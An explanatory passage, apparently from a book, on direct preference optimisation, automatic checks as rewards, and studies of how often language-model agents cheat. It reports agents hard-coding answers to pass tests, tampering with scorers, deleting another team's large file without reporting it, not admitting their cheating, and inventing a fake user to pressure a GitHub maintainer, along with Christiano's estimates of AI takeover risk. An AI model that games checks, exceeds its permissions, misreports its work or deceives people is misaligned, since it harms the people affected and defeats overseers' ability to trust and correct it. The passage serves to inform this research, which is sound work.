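InstructGPT needed a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm that had to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both, called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the same formula for ideal training with a penalty on drift that explained why a robot opened the wrong drawer more often:

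new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

If the reward determines how much each answer's probability changes, then the change in probability also reveals the reward. Rearranging the formula gives

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + constant

The constant is very hard to calculate, because it involves a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, and the comparison formula depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

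P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [log(change in A) − log(change in B)]))

where "change" is the new probability divided by the old one. Before training, both changes are 1, so the prediction is 50%. Suppose training has tripled the probability of A and halved that of B, and β is 0.5. The difference in reward is 0.5 × log(3 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.9, and the predicted preference for A is 71%. Training adjusts the language model directly so that these predictions match people's choices. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's writing degenerate.

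In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual method at controlling the tone of text, summarising and holding a short dialogue, and it is much simpler to run. The language model still learns a reward, but as part of itself. The basic version learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so unless someone collects more and repeats the training, people have no chance to catch the model exploiting the reward in a new way.

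### When a program can mark the answer

A program can judge some answers without a person, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. AI companies now train models using automatic checks like these, which are fast and cheap and can run continuously.

This brings back the hand-written reward. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and three tests check the program. A program that recognises the three test lists and prints stored answers passes every test but can't sort any other list. It exploits the tests much as the pour-and-stop robot exploited the count of yellow pixels. In mathematics, a check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct number reached by bad reasoning. A program that checks a formal proof line by line would catch the bad reasoning, though somebody still has to state the theorem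 correctly.

Many qualities have no such check, including tact, clarity and knowing when to refuse a request. People can judge these by comparing replies, but AI judges are cheaper. Rafailov and colleagues describe methods in which a language model makes the comparisons for a particular quality, such as harmlessness, and people supply only a written guide. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), for example, the judge receives a conversation, two possible replies and a principle, and is instructed to pick the reply that fits the principle better, however good the replies are in other ways. This resembles the toast experiment, where people judged one named quality at a time.

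The public can read and criticise a written principle more easily than thousands of individual choices. But the principle still has to be interpreted, just as the contractors in 2017 had to interpret the instruction to choose the clip in which better things happened. When a language model applies the principle, its mistakes in interpreting it become part of the reward.

A company can combine all of these, using tests for code, people for difficult questions of quality, and AI judges with written principles for the many cases in between. It then has to decide how much each one counts, which is the same problem the engineer had with the heat bonus. For example, an answer that follows the user's instructions but fails a minor test should sometimes beat one that passes every test but ignores the instructions.

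### How often agents cheat

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software, often work under automatic checks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table gives some of the results, taken from the tracker and from Faisal's article:

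| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences at the top are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model may be no worse than some ranked above it. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. All four developers presumably train on automatic checks, which suggests that such training doesn't have to produce an agent that cheats half the time.

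The tracker doesn't show why an agent cheated. The agent that deleted the file may have learned in training that only the amount of free space counts, or it may have been careless about whose file it was. To tell which, researchers would have to change the training and see whether the cheating changes. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 that comes closer to evidence of a cause. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

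An agent's knowledge of the check also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated, which suggests that catching one cheat may not discourage others. Vaid didn't retrain the models, so the results show how agents behave in a situation but not how they came to behave that way.

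Cheating is also hard to catch. Because people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count for the planted loopholes, though agents may also find others. Agents can't be relied on to report their own cheating either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

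### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and argued that there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described RLHF as a temporary measure that doesn't solve the underlying problem. Training rewards a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the scoring as they become more capable.

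His example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a test by the AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented another user to support its request. It treated a person's judgement as an obstacle, which learning from human judgement was supposed to avoid. One incident doesn't show how common this is, or that training on scores caused it.

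Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's estimate that the chance of a takeover in the next three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is a personal judgement, and the cheating rates above can't confirm or refute it. Cheating on a programming test is very different from seizing power, but both would come from the same gap between what the training rewards and what people want, and a more capable agent could do more damage by exploiting it.

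Others have been more hopeful about building on present methods. The blog post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that AI assistants can help the judges. The success of InstructGPT supports the first claim, at least for everyday requests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, also describes how the technical problem could be solved, even in the version he thinks has the highest stakes.

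Christiano still sees value in the methods he helped to invent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published days after the lectures, he expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping systems far more capable than people under control. The remaining hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. People would then have to recognise a good solution, which may be much harder than recognising a good summary.
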